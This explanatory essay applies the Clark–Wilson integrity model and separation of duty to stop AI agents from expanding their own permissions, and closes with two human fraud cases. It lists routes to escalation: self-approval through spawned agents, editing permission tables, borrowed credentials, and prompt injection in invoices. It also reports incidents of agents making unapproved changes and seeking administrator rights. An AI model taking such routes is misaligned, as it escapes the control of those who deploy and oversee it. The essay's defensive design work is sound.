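# Preventing AI agents from expanding their own permissions through well-formed transaction rules

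## How an AI agent can come to hold more authority than it was given

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, together with the program that runs it. Unlike a chatbot that explains an unpaid bill, an agent can open the accounting system and record the bill. It needs access to do this, and whoever deploys it has to decide how much to give. Businesses faced a similar decision about human clerks long before AI, and their computer systems came to rely on two rules. The first is that staff may change important data only through fixed, vetted procedures. The second, which auditors call separation of duty, is that no one may both approve and carry out a sensitive step. David Clark and David Wilson formalized these rules as a model of computer security in 1987. It is an open question whether the same rules, applied to the records of what an agent may do, can stop the agent from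 expanding its own access.

### How an agent acts and who sets its limits

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe agents as language models combined with tools, credentials and an objective. The model picks an action and writes it as a request to a tool. The surrounding program runs the tool, which may read a file, execute a command or contact an outside service. The program then returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. A credential is the password, key or token that a service checks before it responds. Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for finding and calling tools. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) of the US standards agency NIST explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that the protocol relies on OAuth, an existing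 standard for issuing access tokens.

Sandboxes and approval prompts limit which of the model's chosen actions take effect. A sandbox is an operating-system boundary on the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. An approval prompt halts the work until a person answers yes or no. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, distinguishes the two: the sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. In the default setting for local work, Codex can edit files inside its project folder and run routine commands there. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a list of rules that allow an action, deny it or require a prompt. The program, not the model, enforces these rules. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains that instructions to the model shape what it tries to do but don't change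 what the program allows.

People normally write an agent's permissions, and several people may contribute. An administrator can impose settings that individual users, with a few exceptions, cannot override. For instance, the company-wide configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* requires Codex to operate inside the sandbox and to get approval before it contacts unfamiliar internet domains. Within such limits, the user chooses a mode and answers the permission prompts. When a Claude Code user answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command, the program saves a rule to a settings file and applies it to future sessions in the same project.

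Permissions that people set this way tend to be too broad. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a code-hosting service, through a common type of broad token. To summarise one project's open issues, the assistant needs two read-only tools. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can reach. Narrower permissions would mean more approval prompts, which people don't read very critically. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of prompts. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to give an agent only the access its job needs, known as least privilege, when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that fine-grained permission control remains uncommon in practice.

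### Permission and authority

A permission is an entry in a system's records that allows a party to do a specific thing. A party is any person, program or agent that the system identifies separately. Together, these entries make up the permission table, the record of which party may run which procedure on which data. Authority is broader than permission and covers everything a party can bring about in the system, whether or not anyone meant to allow it.

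In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro illustrate the gap with two users. Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he can in effect read the file, although the table still gives him no permission to do so. His authority depends partly on the table, which lets Alice read the file and talk to Bob, and partly on what Alice chooses to do, which the table doesn't show.

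Miller and Shapiro consider only what parties can do while the system's rules work as designed, which is too narrow for agents. If someone leaves an administrator's password in a file that an agent may read, the agent can do whatever the password allows, even though no entry gives it an administrator's rights. A software flaw that lets a program skip a check has the same result. Parkinson and colleagues come closer with "effective authority", which covers every operation that an agent can cause its deployment to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach. Even a written prohibition may not reduce an agent's authority. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against a command matches the text of the command and "isn't a security boundary around the program", and it directs users who need such a boundary to the sandbox. *Conflux* (2026), a paper on preventing privilege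 escalation by agents, uses "authority" to mean only what the access-control system permits, which Miller and Shapiro would call permission.

The gap also limits what anyone can prove. Whether Bob will eventually get a permission depends on the behaviour of everyone who might grant it, which nobody can predict in general. But an analyst can often use the table and the rules for changing it to work out a cautious bound that ignores behaviour. The answer is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Miller and Shapiro note that it is easy to design rules that make this calculation undecidable, meaning that no algorithm will always settle it, but also that researchers have shown several protection systems to be decidable. A company that wants a firm "no" about its agent therefore needs simple rules for changing permissions. It also needs some assurance, which no calculation on the table can provide,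 that nothing outside the table confers authority.

### Three routes to an authority increase

An authority increase is any change that lets an agent do more than its assigned permissions previously allowed. Suppose a company's agent enters supplier invoices. It is allowed to read mail from suppliers and create ledger entries. A finance manager approves the payments, usually twice a day, and the agent has instructions to clear the queue by five o'clock. The agent would finish sooner if it could also approve payments.

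The agent could tell the administrator about the delay and ask for the right to approve payments. This is a proper request, and the company may be glad to learn that the manager is a bottleneck. The risk is that an administrator who has said yes to the last fifty prompts will say yes to this one without much thought, and a single yes can become a standing entry in the table.

Even where the company requires approval, the agent could approve its own request. Its role might include handling access requests, or it might start a second agent and instruct that agent to agree. Both are self-approvals, because the approval comes from the party that asked or from another party it controls. Self-approval through a second agent is harder to notice because the log shows two names. There is a similar doubt about whether a reviewer model, a separate AI model (or a separate run of the same one) that decides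 on an agent's requests in place of a person, is independent of that agent.

The agent could also gain the authority without asking anyone. It might edit the permission table, write a new program that releases payments, borrow the manager's credential, or create a second user account with the permission it lacks. Anyone who compares an edited table with yesterday's copy can see the new permission. If the agent borrows a credential instead, the table doesn't change, and the payment log shows the manager's name. An agent may have access to its own permission table in practice. Claude Code, for example, keeps its saved rules in a settings file inside the project it is working on. It treats the folder containing that file as a protected path, but one of its modes skips all permission prompts, including those for protected paths. Anthropic advises people to use that mode only in isolated environments.

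### Harm that needs no new authority

An agent can do a lot of damage with the permissions it already holds. The invoice agent could gain no authority and still enter a bill from a nonexistent supplier. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar scenario. A user outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) examines the same pattern on scientific supercomputers, where an agent with valid credentials reads something while working and turns to a different action that its account still permits.

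Rules about who may change the permission table do little here. They matter earlier, when someone decides which permissions the agent should have.

Combinations of authorised calls are harder to classify. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a sequence of individually authorised tool calls whose combined effect exceeds what anyone intended to authorise. If the invoice agent could also edit suppliers' bank details, each permission might look harmless alone, but together they would let the agent decide where a payment goes. No entry in the table changes, and checking each call separately would reveal nothing wrong. Separation of duty limits which permissions one party may hold together, so it can rule out such a pair, but only if somebody saw the danger beforehand.

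### An agent on its own task and an agent under an attacker's influence

An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker's involvement. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes for its user beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that, after reading routine, harmless content, responded to each technical failure by trying a more privileged operation, until the system denied it administrator rights.

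In other cases an attacker steers the agent, for example by prompt injection, which is the placing of instructions in text that the agent will read. A supplier's invoice might contain a line telling the agent to approve the bill at once. An investigator needs to know whether an attacker was involved, because they may need to find a criminal if so and retrain the model if not. A permission rule should treat both cases the same way, because the payment system receives the same request in each and cannot reliably determine why the agent sent it.

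*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) makes this argument precise. It applies the same test to every adversary, from one who controls only the text an agent reads to one who has corrupted the model itself. Every possible effect of a call must be among the effects that someone granted before the work began. Because the grant travels on a separate, signed channel, hostile text can change which call the agent makes but cannot add to the granted effects. If the grant covers sending a summary to Alice, and a document tells the agent to copy in Bob, the check refuses the call because disclosure to Bob was not granted. Had the grant named both people, the text could have steered the agent to Bob. The proof assumes that the list of effects for each call is complete, which Wei and Xiong call the hard assumption, and that every effect passes through a check. They have not yet measured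 their access control model in deployment.

A company can distrust the agent, whose next action nobody can foresee, and still trust a few small programs that someone has examined. Clark and Wilson take the same approach. Miller and Shapiro give a good reason not to treat every program as hostile. They complain that security analysts who did so for 30 years wrongly "proved" some useful policies impossible, because they left out programs whose whole purpose is to enforce security.

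### Integrity, and what would count as success

Their model concerns integrity, which means that data changes only in proper ways, rather than confidentiality, which means that only the right people see it. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, an essay on the site Schneier on Security, defines integrity as a guarantee that data is not modified without authorisation and that every transformation of it can be verified. If a competitor reads the company's invoices, confidentiality has failed. If someone alters the account number on one of them, integrity has failed, even if no outsider ever saw it. The permission table is also data, and it mostly needs integrity, since the invoice agent would gain nothing by reading it. Stored credentials are the exception, because an agent that reads a password can use it.

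The question is whether applying rules about proper changes and divided duties to a company's permission table can prevent an agent from increasing its authority on its own decision. Some increases should still be allowed, because an agent's legitimate needs change from one task to the next.

When an agent requests a permission, the process works if an independent party makes the decision, understands what the new entry would allow, and can refuse without the agent bypassing the refusal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, not the agent, should determine when human approval is necessary. To prevent self-approval, the system must reject any approval from the requesting party or a party under its control. This requires more than comparing two names, because the system must track which agents started which others.

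The engineered routes set the most demanding standard. The agencies recommend that organisations "prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges". A sound set of rules should at least stop an agent from writing to the table, creating a new party with wider permissions, or using its own program on payments before someone else has vetted it. However, borrowed credentials and software flaws give an agent authority that is not recorded in the table, as agents from Anthropic and OpenAI have already shown. Preventing this depends on the sandbox and on the soundness of the software that enforces the table.

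## The Clark–Wilson integrity model and its rule on who may change permissions

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, a security director at the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, presented their model in April 1987 in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Most of the paper concerns how a company prevents fraud and error in its accounts. The model's last rule, E4, governs who may change the permission lists that the other rules depend on. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the paper with comments from specialists who met in October 1987 to test it.

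### Why secrecy controls do not prevent fraud

In the 1980s, American work on computer security followed the Orange Book, a set of criteria that the Department of Defense published in 1983. Its central aim was to keep classified information from people without clearance. Controls on reading cannot achieve this alone, because someone who can read a secret document could copy it without its classification marks, and a program could do the same without its user's knowledge. A military system therefore labels every item with a security level. Once a program has read an item, the system stops it from writing to anything with a less restrictive label. The Orange Book calls this check mandatory because users cannot switch it off.

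Clark and Wilson argue that companies are more concerned with preventing fraud and error than with keeping secrets. No employee, however trusted, should be able to change the records in a way that loses assets or corrupts the accounts. Security levels do little to prevent this, because a clerk with the right to write to the ledger can write anything in it. Clark and Wilson wanted the system to list which programs may change each data item and which programs each user may run, so that a clerk could change the ledger only in the ways those programs allow.

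Clark and Wilson had some evidence that the two needs were different. Evaluators using the Orange Book had recently given low ratings to three security packages common in business, RACF, ACF/2 and CA-TopSecret, because they lacked mandatory controls, yet industry considered them rather effective. The operating system Multics, which earned a higher rating, used separate sets of mechanisms for secrecy and for keeping unapproved programs away from databases. This shows that designers had found it useful to build two mechanisms, but it does not prove that one mechanism could never do both jobs, a claim other specialists soon disputed.

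### Bookkeeping as the model

Both of the paper's main ideas come from accounting. Before computers, bookkeepers wrote in ink and corrected a mistake with a new entry, so any erasure was a sign of fraud. In double-entry bookkeeping, each transaction has two parts that must balance. A bookkeeper who writes a cheque records it in the cash account and makes a matching entry under accounts payable. If the matching entry is missing, whoever balances the books will find the error. Clark and Wilson generalise these practices into the well-formed transaction, which lets users change data only in fixed ways that keep it valid.

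Accounts can balance and still be false. An employee could order goods from a fictitious company, record their arrival and pay the bill. Every entry would match, but the goods would not exist, and a computer cannot normally be used to check what is in the warehouse. Separation of duty addresses this problem by splitting the work among four people, with one to authorise the order, one to record the delivery, one to record the invoice and one to authorise payment. Clark and Wilson consider the most basic separation to be that a person who creates or certifies a procedure may not run it on live data. They accept that separation of duty fails if the staff conspire, but say that it has worked well in practice.

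### The nine rules

The model divides data into two kinds. Constrained data is whatever the company wants to protect, such as the ledger. Everything else is unconstrained, including anything a user types. Transformation procedures are the programs that may change constrained data. Verification procedures test whether the constrained data is valid when they run, without changing anything. In an inventory system, verification might include a person counting the boxes on the shelves.

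Clark and Wilson give five certification rules, which require human judgement, and four enforcement rules, which the computer applies at run time.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must properly confirm that all constrained data is valid when they run. |
| C2 | Each transformation procedure must turn valid data into valid data. The certifier lists the data for which this holds. |
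| C3 | The list of who may run which procedure must keep duties separate. |
| C4 | Each transformation procedure must add enough to a log for someone to reconstruct what it did. Procedures can add to the log but not rewrite it. |
| C5 | A procedure that takes in unconstrained data must turn it into valid constrained data or reject it, whatever the input. |
| E1 | The system lets only certified procedures change constrained data, and only the data on their certified lists. |
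| E2 | The system keeps a list of users, procedures and data, and runs only the combinations on that list. |
| E3 | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a procedure. |
| E4 | Only a party with the power to certify may change these lists, and it may not run what it can certify. |

Rules C2 and E1 work as a pair because a procedure that is safe for one kind of data may corrupt another. Kantarcioglu's lecture slides, *Integrity Policies*, give the example of a bank's procedure for investing in its stock portfolio. The procedure may be certified for the portfolio, but it would corrupt customers' balances if it ran on them.

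The list in E2 is the permission table. In *The Clark-Wilson Model*, Young writes each entry as (user, TP, {CDI set}), where TP is a transformation procedure and CDI is a constrained data item. Clark and Wilson acknowledge that E2 makes E1 formally unnecessary, since each E2 entry already names the procedure and its data. They keep both because E1 protects the internal consistency of the data, while E2 allows separation of duty, which keeps the data consistent with the outside world.

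### Why valid data stays valid

These rules support an argument that resembles mathematical induction. Suppose a verification procedure has just confirmed that the data is in a valid state, s₀. Under E1, only certified procedures can change the data from then on. Call them T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, in the order they run, so that sₖ = Tₖ(sₖ₋₁). Under C2, a certified procedure that starts from a valid state leaves a valid state. Since s₀ is valid, s₁ is valid, and so is every later state. Nobody has to inspect the whole history or predict what users will do to establish that the data is still valid.

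The argument holds only if procedures run one at a time, or with the same effect as if they did. Halfway through a transfer, money may have left one account without reaching the other, and a procedure that started then would begin in an invalid state. Clark and Wilson point out that most modern database systems already prevent this. The argument also depends on C2 holding for every valid starting state, including those no tester tried, and on E1 having no exceptions.

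At the October workshop, the group on assurance had serious doubts about the induction, although Clark was a member. Earl Boebert of Honeywell, who wrote the group's report, objected that the paper used "valid" in two senses, first for the data that a single procedure touches and then, in the conclusion, for all the data together. A weak definition would also make the result nearly worthless. If "valid" meant only that the books balance, users could corrupt the accounts in any way that kept the totals matching. The group asked for a proof checked by a theorem prover, even if only for a trivial system.

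This criticism concerns the choice of property more than the logic. The induction is sound for any property of the whole state that every procedure preserves. The difficulty is finding a preservable property that is worth having. This is hard for a company's accounts, because what matters is whether the goods arrived. It is easier for a permission table, because the computer's own records show much of what makes the table valid.

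In their reply to the workshop, Clark and Wilson describe verification procedures as a practical safeguard. Their inductive argument that data stays valid could start from an empty system, which is valid because it holds no data. They still want regular checks, and they accept one commenter's remark that the checks are necessary only because nobody trusts the rest of the method. Firms balance their books once a year for the same reason, even if their controls have been good all year.

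### Rule E4

The lists in E1 and E2 determine what everyone can do, so a user who could edit them could escape every other rule. Clark and Wilson require that no user can change, "by any sequence of operations", either the list of programs for a data item or the list of users for a program. This also rules out indirect changes. For example, a user who cannot edit a list might run a procedure that makes a colleague an administrator, who then edits it. That would break the requirement even if each step were permitted on its own.

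E4 puts this into effect with two provisions. First, only a party that may certify the entries on the lists may change the lists. Without this provision, someone could attach an unexamined program to the payment records, and certification would not control which programs ran. Clark and Wilson call this link between certifying entries and changing the lists the critical feature of the rule. Second, a party that can certify an entity "may not have any execute rights with respect to ...". Otherwise, a manager could certify a program that pays a friend and then run it. Separating certification from execution means this fraud requires a second person.

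The rule is easy to overlook, and Young's slides list only the other eight. The workshop's auditing group would have deleted it as a special case of E2, reasoning that some procedure has to change the lists and that E2 already controls who runs procedures. That is a good reason to treat the lists like other data, but E2 alone doesn't forbid a certifier from running what he or she certifies. Without the separate rule, that ban would hold only if whoever wrote the entries remembered it.

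E4 also leaves some gaps. It applies to one entity at a time, so two certifiers could approve procedures for each other. It also does not stop a certifier from giving a permission to an accomplice. Clark and Wilson concede that the system is less able to prevent misuse by the security officer, who maintains the lists, than by an ordinary user. They don't say who decides which people may certify. Boebert's group saw a possible circularity, because E4 protects the lists by separating duties, and the separation of duties is recorded in the lists.

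### Biba, Lipner and the dispute over labels

Earlier researchers had tried to protect integrity with labels like those used for secrecy. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), by K. J. Biba, assigned integrity levels to programs and data. In Biba's best-known policy, a program may read only data at its own level or higher, and write only to data at its own level or lower. Unreliable information therefore cannot reach data at a higher level. Under this policy, an agent that reads suppliers' emails, which anyone can write, could never write to a permission table with a high integrity level, whatever instructions an email contained.

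The same policy would stop the agent from entering any supplier's bill in a high-integrity ledger. Under Biba's model, a security officer or a trusted process has to raise the bill's integrity rating first. Clark and Wilson call this unrealistic because business systems take in data more often than they do anything else. Their rule C5 instead has someone certify the procedure that checks and accepts input, so nobody has to approve each item.

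Steven Lipner came closer to commercial practice in 1982. In *Lipner's Model*, Young lists the requirements Lipner started from. Users must run existing production software and not write their own. Programmers must work on a separate system, and programs may move into production only through a controlled and audited process. Managers and auditors must be able to see the system's state and logs. Lipner met these requirements by combining secrecy labels with Biba's integrity levels. Clark and Wilson object that his scheme attaches lists of users to programs and to data separately. It has no list of the programs that may change a given data item, so it cannot fully express E1. Coding agents pose a further problem because they routinely write and run programs.

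Two workshop participants, Theodore Lee of Trusted Information Systems and William Shockley of Gemini Computers, each showed how a label-based system could enforce most of the Clark–Wilson rules. Both used partly trusted programs, which may read data with one set of labels and write data with another. Shockley rejected the paper's claim that integrity needs distinct mechanisms. But he found that his labels could not let a user run one procedure on the ledger and another on the payroll without also letting the user run the first procedure on the payroll. To prevent this, the system still needed the list of triples. Clark and Wilson had probably overstated the need for new mechanisms, but they were right that a company needs the list.

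### The workshop and the cost of certification

Thirty-eight researchers, designers, consultants and security managers attended the workshop at Bentley College in Massachusetts. Its sponsors included the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year. One working group strongly supported the ideas and found no flaw that would invalidate them. In their summary, Donn Parker and Peter Neumann of SRI International report general agreement that the model was a useful first approximation, but neither fully consistent nor complete. The final session allowed only negative comments. Participants discussed but did not adopt a proposed conclusion that the model was "a coherent and useful foundation".

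Boebert's group saw the difficulty in the certification rules. It declared the enforcement rules a solved problem, because several existing or planned systems could apply them. Clark and Wilson had already admitted in their paper that certification is "complex, prone to error, and must be repeated after each program change". They hoped that further research would move as much of the burden as possible from certification to enforcement. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that moves towards this goal by having a proof checker verify some of its guarantees.

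The best practical evidence came from William Murray, who described IBM's Advanced Administrative System. IBM began the system in 1966, and by the time of the workshop it had tens of thousands of users and processed hundreds of thousands of transactions a day. Murray argues that the system implemented all nine rules by then, and that it supports the model because it predates it. He was not neutral, since he worked at Wilson's firm and had helped to organise the workshop, but his account includes failures as well as successes.

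The failures concern rule C3. At first, IBM relied on managers not to give their staff incompatible permissions, but auditors found many users who held them. There were too many types of transaction for any manager to know all the conflicts, so IBM built a list of incompatible pairs and had the system warn managers about them. Later audits still found too many exceptions, so IBM made the system block these pairs and let only senior administrators override it. Murray concludes that a large system must enforce C3 itself and cannot leave it to human judgement.

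Strict enforcement caused problems of its own. In another position paper, Murray recalls rules that prevented anyone from holding two particular permissions together, although some employees needed both for their jobs. Managers, meaning no harm, gave these people a second user identity. The system then counted one person as two, which Murray says left the controls confused or even compromised. A company that applies such rules to agents should expect similar pressure to work around them, because an agent that cannot finish its work frustrates the people who deployed it.

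### The permission table as constrained data

Clark and Wilson wrote their rules for business records and used the permission lists to enforce them. Some workshop participants treated the lists themselves as data that needs the same protection. Lee included authorisation tables among the items that only approved transactions may change, and proposed that no user may change his own authorisation. Shockley described the list of triples as a protected database that people could edit only through a trusted program.

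None of them was writing about AI agents. Applying the rules to an agent's permissions is a further inference from the model. The imaginary company with the invoice agent can serve as the test case, with a security officer who decides on new permissions. The permission table contains these rows:

| Party | Procedure | Constrained data |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Enter invoice | Ledger |
| Finance manager | Release payment | Ledger, payment file |
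| Invoice agent | Request grant | Request list |
| Security officer | Approve grant | Request list |
| Grant service | Apply grant | Request list, permission table |

Every procedure also adds a record to the log. Three of them handle changes to the table itself:

- *Request grant* takes a proposed row, checks that the party, procedure and data it names all exist, and puts it on the request list with the name of the requester.
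- *Approve grant* records the security officer's decision on that exact row. This is a small act of certification, because the officer has to judge, under C3, whether the new row would keep duties separate.
- *Apply grant* copies an approved row into the permission table, but only after four checks. The approver must be neither the requester nor the party that would gain the permission, and neither of them may control the approver. The approver must have no right to run the procedure in the row. Someone must have certified that procedure for that data. The new row must not give one party two procedures that the company has listed as incompatible.

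The grant service is a small program that runs *Apply grant* to carry out the officer's decision. It does not choose which rows to add, because E4 allows only a certifier, in this case the officer, to change the lists.

The table is valid if every row either was in the table that the company originally certified or has an approval that passed these checks, and if no party holds an incompatible pair. *Request grant* and *Approve grant* do not write to the table, so they leave a valid table valid. *Apply grant* adds a row only if the table remains valid. By the same induction as before, the table stays valid after any sequence of operations, so the invoice agent can never gain a row without an independent party's approval, however many requests it makes and in whatever order.

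If the security officer could use the ordinary process to give *Approve grant* to another party, one careless decision could create a new approver. To prevent this, the company could fix the rows for *Approve grant* and *Apply grant* at installation and have *Apply grant* reject any request that mentions either procedure. Someone other than the officer must also certify *Approve grant*, since E4 does not let the officer run a procedure that he or she can certify. Lee suggested a two-person rule for setting up such controls. The chain of certifiers then ends with people outside the running system, whom the company has to trust.

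### Three routes, tested against the rules

The agent can use *Request grant* to ask for the right to release payments. Under C5, its message is unconstrained data until the procedure has checked it. The procedure either converts the message into a valid entry on the list or rejects it, even if the request is odd or hostile. The entry doesn't change the permission table, so the system still refuses if the agent tries to release a payment.

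The security officer might approve this request without reading it. That would do no harm here, because the company has listed *Enter invoice* and *Release payment* as incompatible, so *Apply grant* rejects the row. But if the agent asked for a procedure that matches bills to purchase orders, there would be no conflict and the approval would take effect. The company may want the agent to have that procedure, but the rules cannot ensure that the officer, as the independent party, considers the request carefully before approving it.

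The agent cannot simply approve its own grant, because it has no row for *Approve grant*. Starting a second agent does not help, since a new agent begins with no rows and would need someone else's approval to get one. Self-approval is harder to prevent if the company has already given *Approve grant* to a reviewer model that the invoice agent can instruct, because the reviewer's approval is then not independent. The authentication that E3 requires would not detect this, since both parties have genuine identities. The check in *Apply grant* would detect it only if the system had a record that one controls the other.

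In their reply to the workshop, Clark and Wilson raise the human version of this problem when they ask how a computer could tell that two registered users are really one person. Their only answer is more separation of duty. Two people must take part in registering each user, and they must link each account to a real individual. Clark and Wilson also suggest that the system could sort users into separate groups and check that different groups carry out the steps of a task. For agents, a company could put each agent in the same group as everything it starts. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which names Clark and Wilson's model as an ancestor, applies a related rule to the information that agents store. At least two independent parties must support a stored item before it can gain authority. Parties count as independent if they use distinct authenticated channels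 or belong to different administrative domains. This makes it harder for one party to pose as two, but two models on separate channels may still make the same mistake.

The agent could also try to gain the permission without asking. If it tries to edit the table directly, the system refuses under E1, because only *Apply grant* may write there. If it writes its own program to release payments, the system blocks the program from accessing the payment file because nobody has certified it for that file. Kantarcioglu likewise notes that new software counts as unconstrained data until someone certifies it. The agent might instead rewrite a certified procedure. To prevent this, the procedures must be constrained data too, as two of the workshop's groups concluded.

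A second user account would be useless without its own rows in the table. But the register of accounts needs the same protection as the table, or the agent could attach its own password to the finance manager's account. The workshop's identity group proposed this kind of protection, and also wanted one person to authorise each new account and another to create it.

The rules do not stop an agent that uses the finance manager's credential, because the system authenticates the agent as the manager and finds the manager's row in the table. The identity group knew that people give passwords away and that others guess them. It recommended that people who delegate work transfer access explicitly instead of sharing their identity. This would help if the manager would otherwise lend the agent a password to save time, but not if the agent found the password in a file.

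### What the result depends on

The table can keep an agent from gaining a permission without independent approval only under certain conditions. Some follow directly from the induction, and others from the ways the invoice agent might get around it.

1. Every change to the permission table passes through the procedures. If the agent can use a command line to write to the file where the database stores the table, the checks in *Apply grant* never run. Boebert's group warned that strong programs on a weak operating system inherit its weakness.

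2. Certification is correct for every input. *Apply grant* must work properly for any request that an agent could compose, including kinds that the certifier never imagined. One overlooked case is enough to break the induction, and every later state may then be invalid.

3. The certifier and the executor are different parties. This has to hold for the procedures that change permissions as well as for those that move money. It also has to survive staff shortages and reorganisations, when one person may temporarily take on both roles.

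4. Identities are real, and the parties that hold them are independent. A stolen credential makes one party look like another. A second account makes one party look like two, and so does a reviewer that follows the requester's instructions. Separation of duty also fails if two people who really are separate conspire.

5. Nobody can alter the enforcing software. The programs that read the table, authenticate parties and apply the E rules are outside the table's protection unless something underneath them, usually the operating system, prevents tampering. Parker and Neumann report strong feeling among researchers that a secure application is dangerous on a system whose lower layers an intruder can easily take over.

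6. The log is complete. The induction does not use the log at all, and a table could stay valid without one. But if any of the other conditions fails, the log may be the only way to find out. An auditor can compare each row of the table with the recorded approvals and look for rows that have none. IBM's system kept two further logs besides the one that each procedure wrote, so that a faulty procedure could not hide what it had done.

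## Two frauds that tested separation of duty: Dixon, Illinois and Société Générale

Companies divided the work of buying and paying for goods long before Clark and Wilson turned the practice into rule C3. Two large frauds show how that division can fail. In Dixon, Illinois, one official held all the duties for two decades. The French bank Société Générale separated duties on its organisation chart, but one trader could still do much of the work of the people meant to check him.

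### The purchase-to-payment control

Clark and Wilson described the ordinary control on purchases, in which different people handle the order, the delivery, the invoice and the payment. An accounts payable clerk compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery record, and passes it on for payment only if all three agree. Later, someone who had no part in the purchase compares the bank statement with the company's books.

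A buyer who invents a supplier therefore still needs a delivery record, which only the warehouse can make. A clerk who pays a false invoice cannot hide the payment from whoever reads the bank statement. Unlike the other checks, this one uses evidence from outside the company, which no employee can easily alter.

US law is more specific about what financial controls must achieve than about how to achieve it. Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, applies to companies that file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their management must accept responsibility for adequate controls over financial reporting and assess each year whether they work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also report on that assessment. The section does not mention separation of duties.

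The auditors follow AS 2201, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board standard that requires them to test whether a control is well designed and whether people operate it as intended. They must report a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls would miss a material misstatement. If a small company has too few accounting staff to separate duties, the auditors judge whether its alternative controls are effective.

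The most direct requirement is control AC-5 in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards for federal computer systems. Under AC-5, an organisation must identify and document which duties need separating, then define access permissions that support the separation. NIST adds that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", so two people acting together may still succeed.

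### Dixon: one official with every duty

Dixon, a city of about 16,000 people, kept accounts that neither section 404 nor AC-5 covered. Its comptroller, Rita Crundwell, supervised its finances, and Claims Journal (2012) reported that residents had come to trust her with them. In her *Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice, she admitted taking $53,740,394, more than $3,300 per resident, between December 1990 and April 2012. That averages about $2.5 million a year.

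Crundwell opened a secret bank account in the city's name that only she controlled. She moved public money through the city's genuine accounts into the Capital Development Fund. She then wrote cheques on that fund to "Treasurer", signed them as treasurer and paid them into the secret account.

On 8 September 2009, for example, she wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 on two city funds and paid both into the Capital Development Fund. The same day she moved the $350,000 to the secret account. To explain the payment, she made a false invoice from the State of Illinois for a sewer project. She then sent $225,000 to her horse-breeding business, which bought a horse named Pizzazzy Lady with it. A company with ordinary separation of duty would have required a second person to confirm that the state had done the sewer work.

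The yearly audits missed the theft partly because Crundwell showed the auditors false state invoices that matched the payments in the books. If the auditors had asked the state whether it had received the $350,000, they would have caught her. When officials worried about the city's budget, she blamed late tax payments from the state.

The city later sued its accountants and its bank. According to ABA Journal's *Bank and accountants to pay $40M settlement in city embezzlement case*, they agreed to pay $40 million, including about $36 million from the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen. The settlement does not prove negligence, but its size suggests the firm saw a serious risk of losing in court.

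Crundwell also controlled who saw the secret account's bank statements by collecting the city's post herself. When she went on holiday, she had a relative or another employee collect it and set her letters aside, so for 20 years no one discovered the account while she was away.

In the autumn of 2011, while Crundwell was on extended leave, the employee standing in for her asked for the statements of all the city's accounts, according to the FBI affidavit in the case. One statement was for an account the mayor had never heard of, and he contacted the authorities. Shaw Local's *Crundwell pleads guilty to wire fraud charge* (2012) reports that they arrested her at City Hall on 17 April 2012. The stand-in uncovered the account by getting the records from the bank rather than from the post, which Crundwell had arranged for others to sort.

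### Société Générale: duties separated on paper

Banks divide trading in a similar way. Traders in the front office make deals. The middle office checks their positions and results, and the back office confirms each deal with the other side and settles it. French banking rules were firmer about this than the American texts and required strict independence between the units that commit the bank to a deal and the units that validate and settle it.

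Jérôme Kerviel traded turbo warrants, a type of option that lapses if a price crosses a set barrier. He was supposed to hedge them so that Société Générale had little exposure to the market, and his whole desk had a market-risk limit of €125 million. Instead, he made enormous bets on stock-market indices and entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. In *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's inspection department counted 947 of these trades, along with 115 pairs of false trades that hid his profits.

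By the end of October 2007 Kerviel's hidden position had reached €30 billion, and he finished the year with €1.5 billion in concealed profit. In January 2008 he built a new position of €49 billion. The bank discovered it and sold it over three days at a loss of €6.4 billion, which the 2007 profit reduced to a net loss of €4.9 billion. The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had stolen money. He used part of the hidden profit to raise his official results and therefore the bonus he could hope for.

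Kerviel had worked in the middle office before he became a trader, so he knew many of the checks. For instance, the back office did not confirm trades with a delayed start date until a few days before that date. He chose such dates and cancelled the trades before the back office tried to confirm them. When the inspectors later searched the bank for similar frauds, they treated a move from a control job to a trading job as a warning sign.

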